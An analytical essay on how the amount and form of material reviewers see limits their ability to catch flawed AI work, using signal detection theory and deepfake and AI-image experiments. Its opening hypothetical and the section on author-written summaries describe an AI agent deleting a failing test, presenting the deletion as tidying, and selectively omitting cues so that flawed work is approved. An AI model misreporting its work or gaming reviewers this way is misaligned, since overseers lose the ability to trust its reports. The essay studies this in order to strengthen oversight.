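# How the amount and form of what reviewers see limits their ability to tell sound AI work from flawed work

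## What a reviewer sees, and how to measure the reviewer's judgment

In human review of AI work, a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it, but the reviewer rarely sees everything. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, has spent the night changing a company's billing software. By morning there is the changed code, test results, a 200-page log of every command the agent ran, and a half-page summary the agent wrote. An engineer has ten minutes to decide whether the change goes live. She reads the summary, opens the log in two or three places and approves the change.

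The code, the test results and the log make up the full record, which is all that exists of the work. A compressed view is any display made from the full record that leaves part of it out, such as the summary. The channel is everything that passes from the AI's work to the reviewer, including the format, length and selection of what appears on her screen and the ten minutes she has to review it. Its bandwidth is how much information about the work it can carry to her. The channel can change while the work stays the same, as when experimenters present a political speech as text, sound or video and ask people whether it is genuine.

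Suppose that the new code bills some customers twice. The log shows that a test for this case failed and that the agent deleted it. The failed test is a diagnostic cue, a piece of evidence that looks different in flawed and sound work. The engineer may miss it because the summary left it out, because it was on page 140 and she didn't take it in, or because the agent worded the summary so that the deletion seemed like tidying up. These failures have different remedies. To find out how much each one impairs a reviewer's judgment, we need a measure of judgment that does not change when the reviewer merely becomes more cautious.

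### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s, provides a way to measure a reviewer's judgment. In this model, the reviewer combines everything she notices about an output into a single level of suspicion. Flawed outputs raise more suspicion on average than sound ones, but some sound work looks odd and some flawed work looks clean, so the bell curves of suspicion for the two kinds overlap. The reviewer sets a threshold and flags any output that raises her suspicion above it.

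The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed outputs that she flags. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs that she wrongly flags. A lower threshold raises both, whereas a wider gap between the bells lets H rise while F stays where it is. To recover the gap and the threshold from the two rates, one converts each rate to a z-value: the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then:

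d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two bell curves in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means the reviewer is guessing. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. It is negative for a reviewer who is quick to flag and positive for one who is slow to flag. A reviewer who flags 84% of flawed outputs and 16% of sound ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0.

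A single accuracy figure mixes the two quantities. Consider four reviewers who each judge a set of outputs of which half are flawed:

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 80% | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| B | 70% | 10% | 80% | 1.8 | +0.4 |
| C | 97% | 54% | 72% | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| D | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.6 | −1.0 |

Reviewers A, B and C have the same sensitivity, meaning they separate flawed work from sound work equally well. A and B also have the same accuracy, but B misses three times as many flaws as A. C is less accurate than A and B only because of where its threshold is set. D is the best judge of the four, but you can't tell this from the accuracy column.

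*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes the usual evaluations of AI decision support on these grounds. It compares systems that recommend an answer with systems that present evidence on a hypothesis and leave the verdict to the analyst. Users of the two kinds of system may perform equally well overall but make different patterns of errors, and with the hypothesis-driven systems those patterns mainly reflect the analyst's own threshold.

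The formulas have no value when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because no point on a bell curve has all or none of the curve below it. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of outputs before computing each rate. A reviewer who catches all of 25 flawed outputs then has a hit rate of 25.5/26, or 98%. The correction limits d′ to a maximum that depends on the length of the test. A perfect score gives about 4.1 with 25 outputs of each kind and about 3.4 with ten. This limit matters for short tests like those Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) propose for job candidates in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, which models checking tasks with signal detection theory. The formulas also assume that both bells have the same width. When the widths differ, researchers often plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every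 possible threshold (the ROC curve) and report the area under the curve.

### What nine cues are worth

With these measures one can put a price on a narrower view. Suppose that the full record of each output contains nine diagnostic cues, that each separates flawed from sound work by a d′ of 0.6, and that they are independent: among flawed outputs, or among sound ones, the state of one cue gives no hint of the state of another. A reader who weighs them ideally then reaches a combined sensitivity of

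d′ = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₉²)

which comes to √(9 × 0.36), or 1.8. A view that keeps four of the cues allows 1.2, and a view that keeps one allows 0.6. A reviewer with no leaning either way would judge 82%, 73% and 62% of outputs correctly.

Flaws are usually rarer than that calculation assumes. Suppose the base rate, the share of all outputs that are flawed, is 5%, so that 50 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, and the reviewer keeps her false-alarm rate at 10%. She wrongly flags 95 sound outputs however many cues she sees. She catches about 35 of the 50 flaws with all nine cues, about 23 with four, and about 12 with one. More than a quarter of her flags are right with nine cues, but only about one in nine with a single cue. Accuracy is a poor measure of her judgment here, because she judges 89% of the outputs correctly with nine cues, while a person who approved all 1,000 unread would be right 95%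 of the time.

For convenience, the example assumed that all the cues were equally strong. If one cue (the deleted test, say) instead has a d′ of 1.5 and the other eight (slightly odd file names, an unusually long run) have 0.3 each, the combined d′ is 1.72 for the full set and 0.85 for the eight weak cues. At the same 10% false alarm rate, the reviewer catches about 34 flaws with all nine cues, 29 with the strong cue alone and 17 with the eight weak ones. A view with only one of the nine cues can therefore be nearly as good as the full record, and much better than a view with the other eight.

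Compression reduces d′ even less when cues overlap. If the nine equal cues have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, their combined d′ falls from 1.8 to about 0.98, and four of them give 0.87. The five extra cues, which added a good deal when independent, now mostly repeat what the other four show.

A view can also keep a cue but remove detail from it. The log shows which tests passed, by what margin and after how many attempts, while the summary shows only "tests passed". Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how much sensitivity is lost when an aid gives a person a yes or no instead of a graded reading. If the person and the aid each have a d′ of 1, graded information would permit a combined d′ of 1.41, and a yes/no signal about 1.3. A yes/no aid with a d′ of 0.5 would raise the same person only to 1.08. These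 are best cases, which require the person to give the aid exactly the right weight. Someone who puts too much trust in a weak aid, such as a reassuring line at the top of a summary, can do worse than they would have alone.

The sum of squares is likewise an upper limit on what people do with several cues, and there is some disagreement about how far below it they fall. *Seeing and Hearing a Word* collects perception experiments from 23 papers and scores how well people added one cue to another, from 0 for no benefit to 1 for the ideal. The average was 0.89 when people perceived the cues as aspects of the same thing and 0.37 when they perceived them as different things. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* reports that people combine cues optimally in many experiments, and that some apparent shortfalls may arise because the noise in the cues does not follow a bell curve. Both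 papers concern sights and sounds, but a deleted test and an odd file name are surely "different things" too, so it would be rash to assume that a reviewer reaches the full 1.8.

### Where the threshold ought to sit

Holding false alarms at 10% was an arbitrary choice. Signal detection theory also gives the best threshold, given the base rate p and the costs of the two errors. In the form that Meyer and Kuchar use, the reviewer should flag an output when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from flawed work as from sound work, where

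β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

and the natural logarithm of β equals c × d′. With flaws at 5% and equal costs, β is 19. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.8 should then set c at about 1.6, where she catches some 12 of the 50 flaws and wrongly flags about five sound outputs. With a d′ of 0.6, the best c is 4.9, so far out that she would flag practically nothing. Her review is then worthless. The view she has is so thin that no evidence it is likely to contain could outweigh the rarity of flaws, and she may as well approve everything.

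If a missed flaw does 19 times the harm of a false alarm, the best threshold moves back to the midpoint. The reviewer with nine cues then catches 41 flaws and raises about 175 false alarms, while the reviewer with one cue catches 31 and raises about 363. A narrow channel can therefore lead to missed flaws or to false alarms, depending on which error the reviewer tries harder to avoid.

In practice, people move their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. Meyer and Kuchar cite examples of this "sluggish beta" from laboratory studies and from industrial inspection, dental imaging and military target detection. A reviewer used to one rate of flaws will not fully adjust when a new model changes that rate.

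### Why an ideal reader gains nothing from a summary

As the cue examples suggest, a reader who makes perfect use of what they see never does better with a smaller view. A summary drawn only from the full record cannot carry more information than the record does about whether the work is flawed, however it rewords, sorts or highlights the material. This follows from the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory.

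One display is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other alone, perhaps with random noise added. David Blackwell proved in 1951 that an ideal decision-maker does at least as well with the original as with the garbled version, whatever the base rate and however much each kind of error matters. A summary made from the full record alone is a garbling of that record, so at any fixed false alarm rate, the best hit rate a reviewer can achieve with the summary is no higher than the best she can achieve with the full record.

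The converse also holds, so if neither of two displays is a garbling of the other, each is better for some decision. Suppose one display shows only the result of a safety check that fails on a third of flawed outputs and never on sound ones, while another shows graded cues worth a d′ of 1.2. A reviewer who can accept false alarms on only 1% of sound outputs catches about 34% of flaws with the safety check and 13% with the graded cues. If the reviewer can accept false alarms on 20%, the safety check catches about 47% and the graded cues 64%, so which display is more informative depends on what the review is for.

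Both theorems assume that the summary draws only on the record. A summariser that reruns the tests, or looks up a source that the agent only cited, adds new evidence, and its summary may well help the reviewer more than the record would. But a summariser can also introduce errors that were not in the record.

### Attention as a second bottleneck

The theorems compare displays for an ideal reader. A busy engineer given a 200-page log judges only from what she takes in during the ten minutes she spends on it. Nobody would expect her to decide better from the log than from a good half page, and this is consistent with the theorems.

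The record passes through the display and then through the reviewer's attention, and evidence can be lost at either stage. What she absorbs from skimming the log and what she absorbs from reading the summary are both garblings of the record, but neither is necessarily a garbling of the other, so the theorems don't determine which serves her better.

In the example with nine equal cues, an engineer who finds two of them in ten minutes with the log has a d′ of 0.85. If she instead reads all four cues in a half-page summary, her d′ is 1.2. The gap widens when the cues are unequal. A reviewer who finds two of the nine at random will miss the strong cue seven times out of nine, which leaves her with a d′ of 0.42, when a one-line note about the deleted test would have given her 1.5. A summary helps by directing the reader's attention to the diagnostic cues, but only if whoever made it knew which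 cues those were, and in novel work often nobody does.

More time does not by itself remove the bottleneck, because attention fades over a long watch. Psychologists have studied this problem under the name "vigilance" since Norman Mackworth's research during the Second World War. It is worst when the signals are rare, as errors are for a reviewer whose AI system mostly gets things right.

### When the party under review writes the summary

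So far, the display has dropped cues without regard to what they revealed. But the engineer's summary came from the agent whose work she was judging. An author with a stake in approval, whether an AI system or the people who run it, may do far more damage by dropping the same number of cues. In the unequal example, average d′ is about 1.6 when one of the nine cues is dropped at random, but d′ is 0.85 when the author chooses which cue to drop.

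Knowing how the author chooses what to disclose doesn't fully protect the reviewer either. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's model of "Bayesian persuasion" examines how far a sender can influence a perfectly rational receiver by committing in advance to a disclosure rule. Suppose a reviewer rejects any output with more than a 2% chance of being flawed. If 5% of 1,000 outputs are flawed, she would reject them all without more information. The author, who knows which are flawed, attaches the note "no issues to report" to the 950 sound outputs and to 19 of the 50 flawed ones. The reviewer knows this rule. Just under 2% of the 969 outputs with the note are flawed, so by her own standard she is right to approve them all, including the 19 flawed ones. If the author had attached the note only to sound outputs, she would have approved no flawed ones.

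In practice the reviewer seldom knows the rule for what the summary includes, and she is worse off for it. If she takes the summary for a neutral extract and it mentions no failed tests, she concludes that no tests failed. A reviewer who suspects the author can instead treat the omission as a cue, and may do well to check the log for what the summary leaves out. The same half page supports different conclusions depending on who wrote it and why, and counting its words or cues will not capture that difference.

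### Error detection in human oversight

Laws and guidelines in many countries now require human oversight of AI in high-risk settings. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that such oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and that signal detection theory is the right tool for studying it. On their account, features of the task, the AI system and the person may each affect the overseer's sensitivity (the ability to tell errors from correct outputs), criterion (the readiness to report an error), or both. A designer can therefore ask which of these an interface changes, rather than only whether it "supports oversight". For example, a warning banner that makes people flag more outputs, whether sound or flawed, changes their criterion but not their sensitivity.

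Langer and colleagues count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors, but unfairness takes more care to score. A diagnosis can be checked against the patient's actual condition, whereas someone must choose a standard of fairness before a reviewer's judgment of a refused loan can be scored as a hit or a false alarm. That standard also determines what the reviewer needs to see. If fairness means similar refusal rates across groups, a single application holds little evidence about it, however long the reviewer studies the file. *KEEPING AN EYE ON AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore assigns group fairness to a slower kind of oversight that uses data from many decisions.

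In *MEET YOUR NEW COLLE(AI)GUE* (Braun, Greve and colleagues, 2022), 187 people, most of them students, played recruiters and checked details that an AI had extracted from five CVs. The original CV appeared beside the extracted details, so the correct answer was always on the screen. Participants found 93.8% of the errors when the AI made 20 and 87.7% when it made five. Colours and lines that linked each detail to its place in the CV, together with a display of the AI's certainty, raised detection from 88.1% to 93.2%. Showing the details in batches of four to six made no significant difference overall, but it raised detection from 84.4% to 90.6% when errors were rare.

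These results fit the idea that attention is a bottleneck, since the layout changed what people found even though the evidence was there throughout. They have two weaknesses. The certainty display showed low values only where the AI had gone wrong, so it pointed at the errors as well as making them easier to check. Braun and colleagues also scored only the share of errors found, a hit rate without a false alarm rate, so the drop from 93.8% to 87.7% may not mean that participants became worse at telling errors from correct work. If false alarms fell at the same time from, for example, 5% to 2%, d′ would barely have changed. Participants would have become less willing to flag errors, which is optimal under the theory when errors are rare.

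*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023), by much the same team, reports two further online experiments on checking extracted information. One varied what participants learned before they began, and the other varied the design of the information during the task. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors, so designers can influence error detection through reviewers' preparation as well as through the screen.

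Experts have this difficulty too. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 physicians and final-year medical students, more than a third of them students, classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy over four blocks, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block they also mismatched the sound and its visual display as an extra sign of a malfunction. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them had to commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's advice, a safeguard that many researchers recommend, and in the last block this half did worse than the others (52% against 65%). Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants said without prompting that they had noticed the AI getting less reliable. When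 asked directly, 37.5% said so.

The unaided judgments of those who committed first held steady across the blocks, so the sounds had not become harder to classify. These physicians had the evidence, and the AI's verdict still pulled them away from it. We cannot tell from the percentages whether they became less sensitive to the AI's errors or less ready to overrule it. In the first block the group scored below the AI, so its members must have overruled some correct advice. In the last block all the advice was wrong, so the 58% is purely a hit rate, and no one could have raised a false alarm by overruling correct advice.

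## Political speeches shown as text, sound or video

To measure how seeing less of a piece of work affects people's judgment of it, an experimenter must keep the work the same and change only what people see. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) did this with real and fabricated political speeches in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*. They ran five preregistered experiments with 2,215 paid participants, and repeated the first with 41,313 volunteers who had found the experiment's website through search engines or the news. The speeches last about 20 seconds, so participants can take in everything they are given. Limited attention therefore has little effect, and differences between formats mostly reflect evidence missing from the more restricted ones.

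In 2008 the communication scholar S. Shyam Sundar described the "realism heuristic", which predicts that people trust video and sound more than text because they look and sound more like the real world. If so, a fabricated speech should deceive more people as a video than as a transcript. Earlier tests had disagreed. Sundar and two colleagues found that people believed three false news stories more as videos than as text or audio. But in research described in WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, Barari, Lucas and Munger convinced over 40% of a representative sample of Americans that invented scandals had happened, and text headlines and audio recordings worked just as well as deepfake videos. Both teams used only a handful of fakes. They also measured how many people believed a fake, which is only a miss rate and cannot separate sensitivity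 (how well people tell real from fake) from criterion (how readily they call something fake).

### One speech in seven formats

In *The Presidential Deepfakes Dataset* (2021), Sankaranarayanan, Groh and colleagues describe the 32 clips of Joe Biden or Donald Trump giving a political opinion, half of them fabricated. For each fake, they wrote a script in the president's style, recorded an impressionist reading it, and used a lip-sync algorithm to fit the mouth in real footage to the new words.

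Experiment 1 used seven formats: a transcript, sound alone, silent video, video with sound, and subtitled versions of the last three. Each participant judged each speech only once, in a random format. Participants knew that half the speeches were fake, and they learned the right answer after every judgment. The table shows the share of speeches people judged correctly, and results from Experiment 3, which used improved fakes.

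| Format | Experiment 1a (501 paid participants) | Experiment 1b (41,313 volunteers) | Experiment 3 (1,006 paid participants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 43% | 58% |
| Silent video | 64% | 65% | – |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 65% | 62% |
| Sound | 81% | 74% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 83% | 74% |

In Experiment 1a, people who both saw and heard the clips recognised 87% of the fakes and 85% of the real speeches, which gives a false alarm rate of 15% and a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.2. Groh and colleagues report percentages, and the d′ values here are calculated from them. If people favoured neither answer, 57% accuracy on transcripts corresponds to a d′ of about 0.35, 64% on silent video to about 0.7, and 81% on sound to about 1.8. Sensitivity was more than four-fifths lower with transcripts than with the full clips.

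The formats rank in the order that Blackwell's theorem predicts for an ideal reader. Anyone could type a transcript from the audio or extract the audio from the video, and in each case people did worse with the reduced version. Subtitles added nothing to video with sound (85%), since the soundtrack already contained the words.

Sound and picture together helped viewers slightly more than the sum-of-squares rule predicts for independent cues. Silent video at 0.7 and sound at 1.8 should combine to about 1.9, but the observed figure is 2.2. In Experiment 3, the rule predicts about 1.0 for sound combined with subtitled silent video, but the observed figure is 1.3. These numbers are rough, but a likely reason for the difference is that only viewers with both sound and picture can check whether the lips match the voice.

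Software was only slightly better than people at judging the pictures. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran the winning program from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a large public contest, on the same 32 videos. It classified 69% of them correctly and mistook six of the eight Trump fakes for real videos.

People had little sense of how much worse they judged speeches in the narrower formats. *Human Detection of Political Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and Picard, 2022), an early version of the study, analysed judgments from 3,347 people. They did better than chance on only 7 of the 32 transcripts, compared with at least 29 of the 32 speeches in every format with sound. Yet readers of transcripts reported an average confidence of 81%, on a scale where 50% meant a pure guess. Sound and picture together raised that by only 12 points. If reviewers of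 AI work are similar, asking them how sure they feel will not reveal that they were shown too little.

### How the words alone can mislead

The volunteers' score of 43% on transcripts is worse than guessing, so the text misled many of them. This is possible because half of the real speeches and half of the fakes express views that the public associates with the speaker, while the rest go against those views. A separate group of 84 raters confirmed that the speeches came across this way. A reader with only a transcript can do little except ask whether the speaker would say such a thing, which leads them to believe fakes that are in character and disbelieve real speeches that are not.

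In one fake speech, Trump says he has a "phenomenal, yes phenomenal amount of respect for women". Only 32% of people who read the transcript in Experiment 3 recognised it as fake, according to the tables in Groh and colleagues' preprint. Readers appear to have done just as badly with a real speech in which Biden accepts his church's teaching that life begins at conception.

This explains how readers' accuracy could fall to 50%, but not how it could fall lower. If in-character speeches are as common among the fakes as among the real ones, asking "would he say that?" should leave readers at chance. To score 43%, readers must have found the fake scripts more typical of the two presidents than their actual words. That is quite possible, because the researchers wrote the scripts to imitate each president's manner, whereas real speech has hesitations and odd turns that look strange on the page.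 A score of 43% corresponds to a signal detection d′ of about −0.35, and a negative d′ means that people noticed a real difference but interpreted it backwards.

About three-quarters of the volunteers were outside the United States, and they may have had only a vague idea of what either president would say. In the early version of the study, the first few thousand volunteers scored 53% on transcripts, on a measure that weights each answer by the person's confidence. The worse-than-guessing result may therefore depend on the sample and the scoring, but every group scored close to guessing.

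Judging a speech by its content is reasonable, since it can catch careless fakes. *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate* (2025) notes qualitative evidence that people tend to doubt deepfakes whose arguments stray from a politician's known positions. But judging by content doesn't catch fakes that keep to those positions, and it makes people more likely to doubt a real speech in which a politician says something unexpected.

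The same habit can even make additional information harmful. In the early version, Groh and colleagues found that subtitles lowered accuracy by 6.8 points on real silent videos whose content was out of character. More information would not make an ideal reader less accurate, so these viewers must have given the words too much weight and the picture too little. The drop disappeared among people who correctly answered all three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong.

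### Synthetic voices and hidden odds

How much a channel such as sound helps viewers detect a fake also depends on how well it has been faked. For Experiment 2, in June 2023, Groh and colleagues remade the fakes with better footage and visual touch-ups. They made two versions of each, one with an impressionist's voice and one with a synthetic voice modelled on recordings of the president. The 302 participants watched the clips with sound, without feedback and without knowing how many were fake. They recognised 83% of the fakes with an impressionist's voice, 72% of those with a synthetic voice, and 86% of the real speeches. Although the format was the same throughout, d′ was about 2.0 for the impressionist's fakes and 1.7 for the synthetic ones. In *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), a separate study of speech without pictures, 529 listeners spotted synthetic voices 73% of the time,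 and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly.

Experiment 3 tested the synthetic-voice fakes in four of the formats. Accuracy on transcripts hardly changed from Experiment 1a (58% against 57%), as expected given that the scripts were the same. Accuracy fell from 81% to 65% on sound and from 86% to 74% on video with sound. The better voices probably explain much of these drops, although the visuals had also improved and participants no longer received feedback.

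The effect of format varied widely between speeches. In one fake, Trump praises Ramadan and Eid and claims a great relationship with Muslims. The preprint's tables show that 41% of people judged it correctly from the transcript, 54% from silent video, 66% from sound and 81% from video with sound. In another, Biden argues that protecting companies from liability matters more than financial relief for teachers. About 70% judged that one correctly, whether from the transcript or the video. People were more accurate with video and sound than with the transcript on 21 of the 32 speeches, by a statistically significant margin.

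Experiment 3 also varied the share of speeches that were fake, which was 20% for half of the participants and 80% for the other half. Participants were not told the share. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the 80% group was 7.2 points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fakes, because they labelled fewer speeches of both kinds as fake. For video with sound, the regression results in Groh and colleagues' preprint imply a d′ of about 1.5 in the 20% group and 1.4 in the 80% group, with criteria of about −0.13 and +0.13.

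The threshold had moved in the wrong direction. If the two errors were equally bad, the best criterion would have been about +0.9 where fakes were rare and −1.0 where they were common. A "sluggish beta" at least moves in the right direction, but people in that earlier research had some means of learning the rate, which people here lacked. Groh and colleagues suggest that people do not expect most of what they see to be fake, and so hesitate to call clips fake even when most are. People may also have judged each clip by comparison with the others, so that a fake among fakes looked normal. With the same sensitivity and the best threshold, both groups could have scored about 85% on video instead of 75%.

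### Real footage with a doubtful voice

In the earlier comparisons, adding sound or video also added evidence. In Experiment 4, adding video made the speeches more realistic but gave participants almost no further evidence. Groh and colleagues had an impressionist record the words of the 16 real speeches, then stretched and shifted the recordings by hand to match the president's lip movements. The 206 participants heard either the president or the impressionist, with or without the footage, and had to decide whose voice it was. The footage was always genuine, so it could not help them, apart from small flaws in the timing.

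If "actor" is the signal to detect, the results are as follows:

| Format | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 85% | 24% | 1.7 | −0.17 |
| Sound with genuine video | 75% | 16% | 1.7 | +0.17 |

Accuracy was about 80% in both formats and sensitivity was the same, but the criterion changed. Participants attributed 55% of the recordings to an actor with sound alone and 45% with the footage added, while the true share was half. Seeing the president speak made them more inclined to believe that the voice was his, whether or not it was.

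This is the realism heuristic, so "seeing is believing" is partly right. It is compatible with the evidence that people detect fakes better on video, because that evidence concerns sensitivity (how well people tell real from fake), while the saying concerns the criterion (how readily they call something real). When a forger has altered the picture, video provides cues that more than offset any extra trust. In the early version of Experiment 1, people called only 37% of transcripts fake, compared with 52% to 54% of the clips with sound, so they trusted text more. When the picture is genuine and the deception lies elsewhere, video provides no such cues and the extra trust remains.

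When fakes are closer to being as rare as they are in everyday life, adding video is easy to mistake for an improvement. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recordings have an actor's voice. People who only heard the sound would miss about 8 of these fakes and wrongly flag about 232 real recordings. People who also saw the footage would miss about 13 and wrongly flag about 148. Accuracy would rise from 76% to 84%, so an evaluation that reported only accuracy would make the video seem helpful. But people would be no better at telling the voices apart, and they would miss about 60% more fakes.

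### Viewers whom nobody had warned

In all of these experiments, participants knew that they were looking for fakes. In Experiment 5, Groh and colleagues removed that advantage by asking only what came to mind. They showed 200 people ten speeches each, using the synthetic-voice fakes from Experiment 3. Participants had to write at least 50 characters and spend at least 30 seconds on each speech. Three of the researchers then judged, by majority vote, whether each comment expressed a suspicion that the speech was fabricated.

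| Format | Fakes suspected | Real speeches suspected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 7.3% | 4.8% | 0.21 | 1.6 |
| Sound | 13.0% | 8.6% | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| Silent video | 17.5% | 6.0% | 0.62 | 1.2 |
| Video with sound | 32.4% | 6.0% | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The last two columns are again calculated from the reported rates. Each rate is based on about 250 comments, so the values for transcripts and sound are too close to tell apart, and neither is clearly above zero. Video with sound is clearly better than both. People suspected fakes more than four times as often with it as with the transcript, while their suspicion of real speeches barely changed.

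Even so, people who saw and heard a fake failed to remark on it two times out of three. Participants in Experiment 3, who were asked to judge the same fakes, caught about 77% of them on video. Most of the difference comes from the criterion, which rose from around zero in Experiment 3 to 1.0. At Experiment 3's sensitivity, that shift alone would have lowered the hit rate to about 39%, and somewhat lower sensitivity accounts for the rest.

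Comments are an imperfect measure of suspicion, since a person may have a doubt and not write it down. But when the researchers included a blatantly fake clip, in which a man's face and glasses change shape, 86.5% of the responses mentioned distortions like these. The scoring of comments was also less reliable for text. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged across pairs of researchers from 0.35 to 0.72 on transcripts and from 0.69 to 0.90 on video with sound. Noisy scoring pushes d′ towards zero, so the transcripts may have been a little more informative than the table suggests.

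Participants who happened to see the blatant fake first expressed suspicion of 6.3 percentage points more of the real speeches and 7.4 points more of the fakes, though the second increase fell just short of statistical significance. The blatant fake seems to have acted as a warning that made people more likely to flag speeches but no better at telling real ones from fakes.

### From presidents to AI agents

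The percentages will not apply to the review of AI work. The experiments used two of the most familiar voices in the world, and nobody is as familiar with what a new AI agent's good work looks like. The viewers were members of the public, not specialists. The fakes date from 2023 at the latest, and *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) already treats collections of real-world fakes from 2021 and 2022 as outdated. As forgers get better at voices and faces, the advantage of audio and video over text may shrink, as it did between Experiments 1 and 3.

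Transcripts did so badly for a reason that applies beyond speeches. The forger chose the words and could make them as plausible as they liked, but the voice and lips were harder to control, and viewers could detect the fakes from them. An agent's summary is like the script, because the agent writes it for the reader. The command log and test results are more like the voice and lips, since they are largely by-products of doing the work (unless the agent can edit them). A reviewer who reads only the summary is judging the work from the part that is easiest to make convincing. A reviewer who also reads the log can check whether the two agree, much as viewers could compare the lips with the voice.

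Experiment 4 suggests a risk in adding material to a review screen. Suppose an agent claims to have fixed a fault, and the interface shows a genuine screenshot of the program running. If the screenshot would look the same with the fault still there, it is comparable to the real footage. Reviewers may approve more of the work, and more confidently, without getting better at telling which fixes succeeded.

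The speech experiments differ most from AI review in how little extra time the richer formats took. Watching a 20-second clip with sound takes about as long as watching it without, and not much longer than reading its transcript. An engineer who gets a 200-page log instead of a half-page summary has far more to read in the same ten minutes.

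## AI-generated images seen for one second or twenty

Viewers take in less of the evidence in a picture when it stays on the screen for one second than when it stays for twenty. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*. Between February and August 2024, 50,444 visitors to their website made 749,828 judgments about whether a picture of people was a photograph or AI-generated.

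The main set held 149 photographs and 450 images generated by Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. After a visitor had judged five pictures, the site randomly assigned each later picture a display time of 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or no limit. Because the times were random, careful people choosing to look longer can't explain the differences in accuracy.

| Display time | AI images judged correctly | Photographs judged correctly | d′ | AI images at chance level |
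|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 72% | 1.2 | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 77% | 1.5 | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | about 77% | 1.6 | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | about 77% | 1.65 | 17% |

The d′ values are calculated from the two accuracy columns, assuming that accuracy on photographs stayed at 77% after levelling off at five seconds. The criterion stayed within 0.1 of zero, so nearly all of the change was in sensitivity.

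By the sum-of-squares rule, the square of d′ measures how much independent evidence a viewer has used. The first second supplied 1.4 units, each of the next four added about 0.2, and each of the last fifteen added less than 0.04. A viewer who saw a picture for one second therefore had about half the evidence of one who saw it for twenty. If every second had been as useful as the first, d′ would have reached 2.6 at five seconds and 5.2 at twenty.

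The last column shows the share of generated images on which visitors were at chance level, which was 43% at one second and 17% with 20 seconds or no limit. Kamali and colleagues describe these images in one place as "below random chance" and in another as consistent with guessing. The second description fits the averages better. If 43% of the images had scored below 50%, the rest would have had to average at least 89% to bring the mean up to 72%, even though the analysis excluded every image that more than 90% of visitors got right.

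### Flaws that take time to find

The benefit of extra viewing time depends on the kind of flaw. Kamali and colleagues annotated the images that fewer than 80% of visitors had judged correctly and found mainly three types of flaw. Anatomical flaws include extra fingers and merged limbs, and stylistic flaws include waxy skin and film-like lighting. Functional flaws are objects that could not work as shown, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that blends into a jacket.

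Between one second and unlimited time, accuracy rose by 18 points on images with functional flaws and by 11 points on images with either of the other types. Waxy skin is visible at a glance. To notice the guitar strings, a viewer has to look away from the face, and must also know how guitar strings should look. Visitors' written comments fit this explanation. Only 21% of them mentioned functional flaws, which the researchers found in 59% of the annotated images, while 61% mentioned anatomy, which was at fault in 51%. (The comparison is loose, because the comments also covered easier images.)

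The gain from longer viewing shrinks because the flaws that are easy to find run out. Once someone has noticed a sixth finger, looking longer adds almost nothing to their judgment. Extra time helps a lot with some images, such as one fake that visitors recognised 27% of the time after one second and 70% after twenty. In other images, most people never find a flaw.

Photographs contain no such flaw to find, which may be why accuracy on them stopped rising so early. Finding nothing after a long search should reassure viewers that a photograph is real, but the longer they look, the more likely they may be to notice a real shadow or bent hand that looks odd.

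### Images that someone has picked

Kamali and colleagues generated more than 3,000 images and kept those that did not look artificial at first glance, so the 450 fakes were not typical output. To measure the effect of this selection, they took 39 of the chosen images and reran each prompt at least 11 times, keeping every result. The chosen images were harder to detect than 84% of the 482 new ones. For one prompt, 37% of visitors recognised the chosen image as a fake, compared with 42% to 83% for twelve new images.

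Curation lowered detection most for the most convincing fakes. The drop was 31 percentage points among images that 30% to 50% of visitors had recognised as AI-generated, compared with 4 points among those that more than 80% had recognised. Part of this difference comes from grouping images by how often they were recognised, because an image that very few people catch is usually an unusually good result for its prompt.

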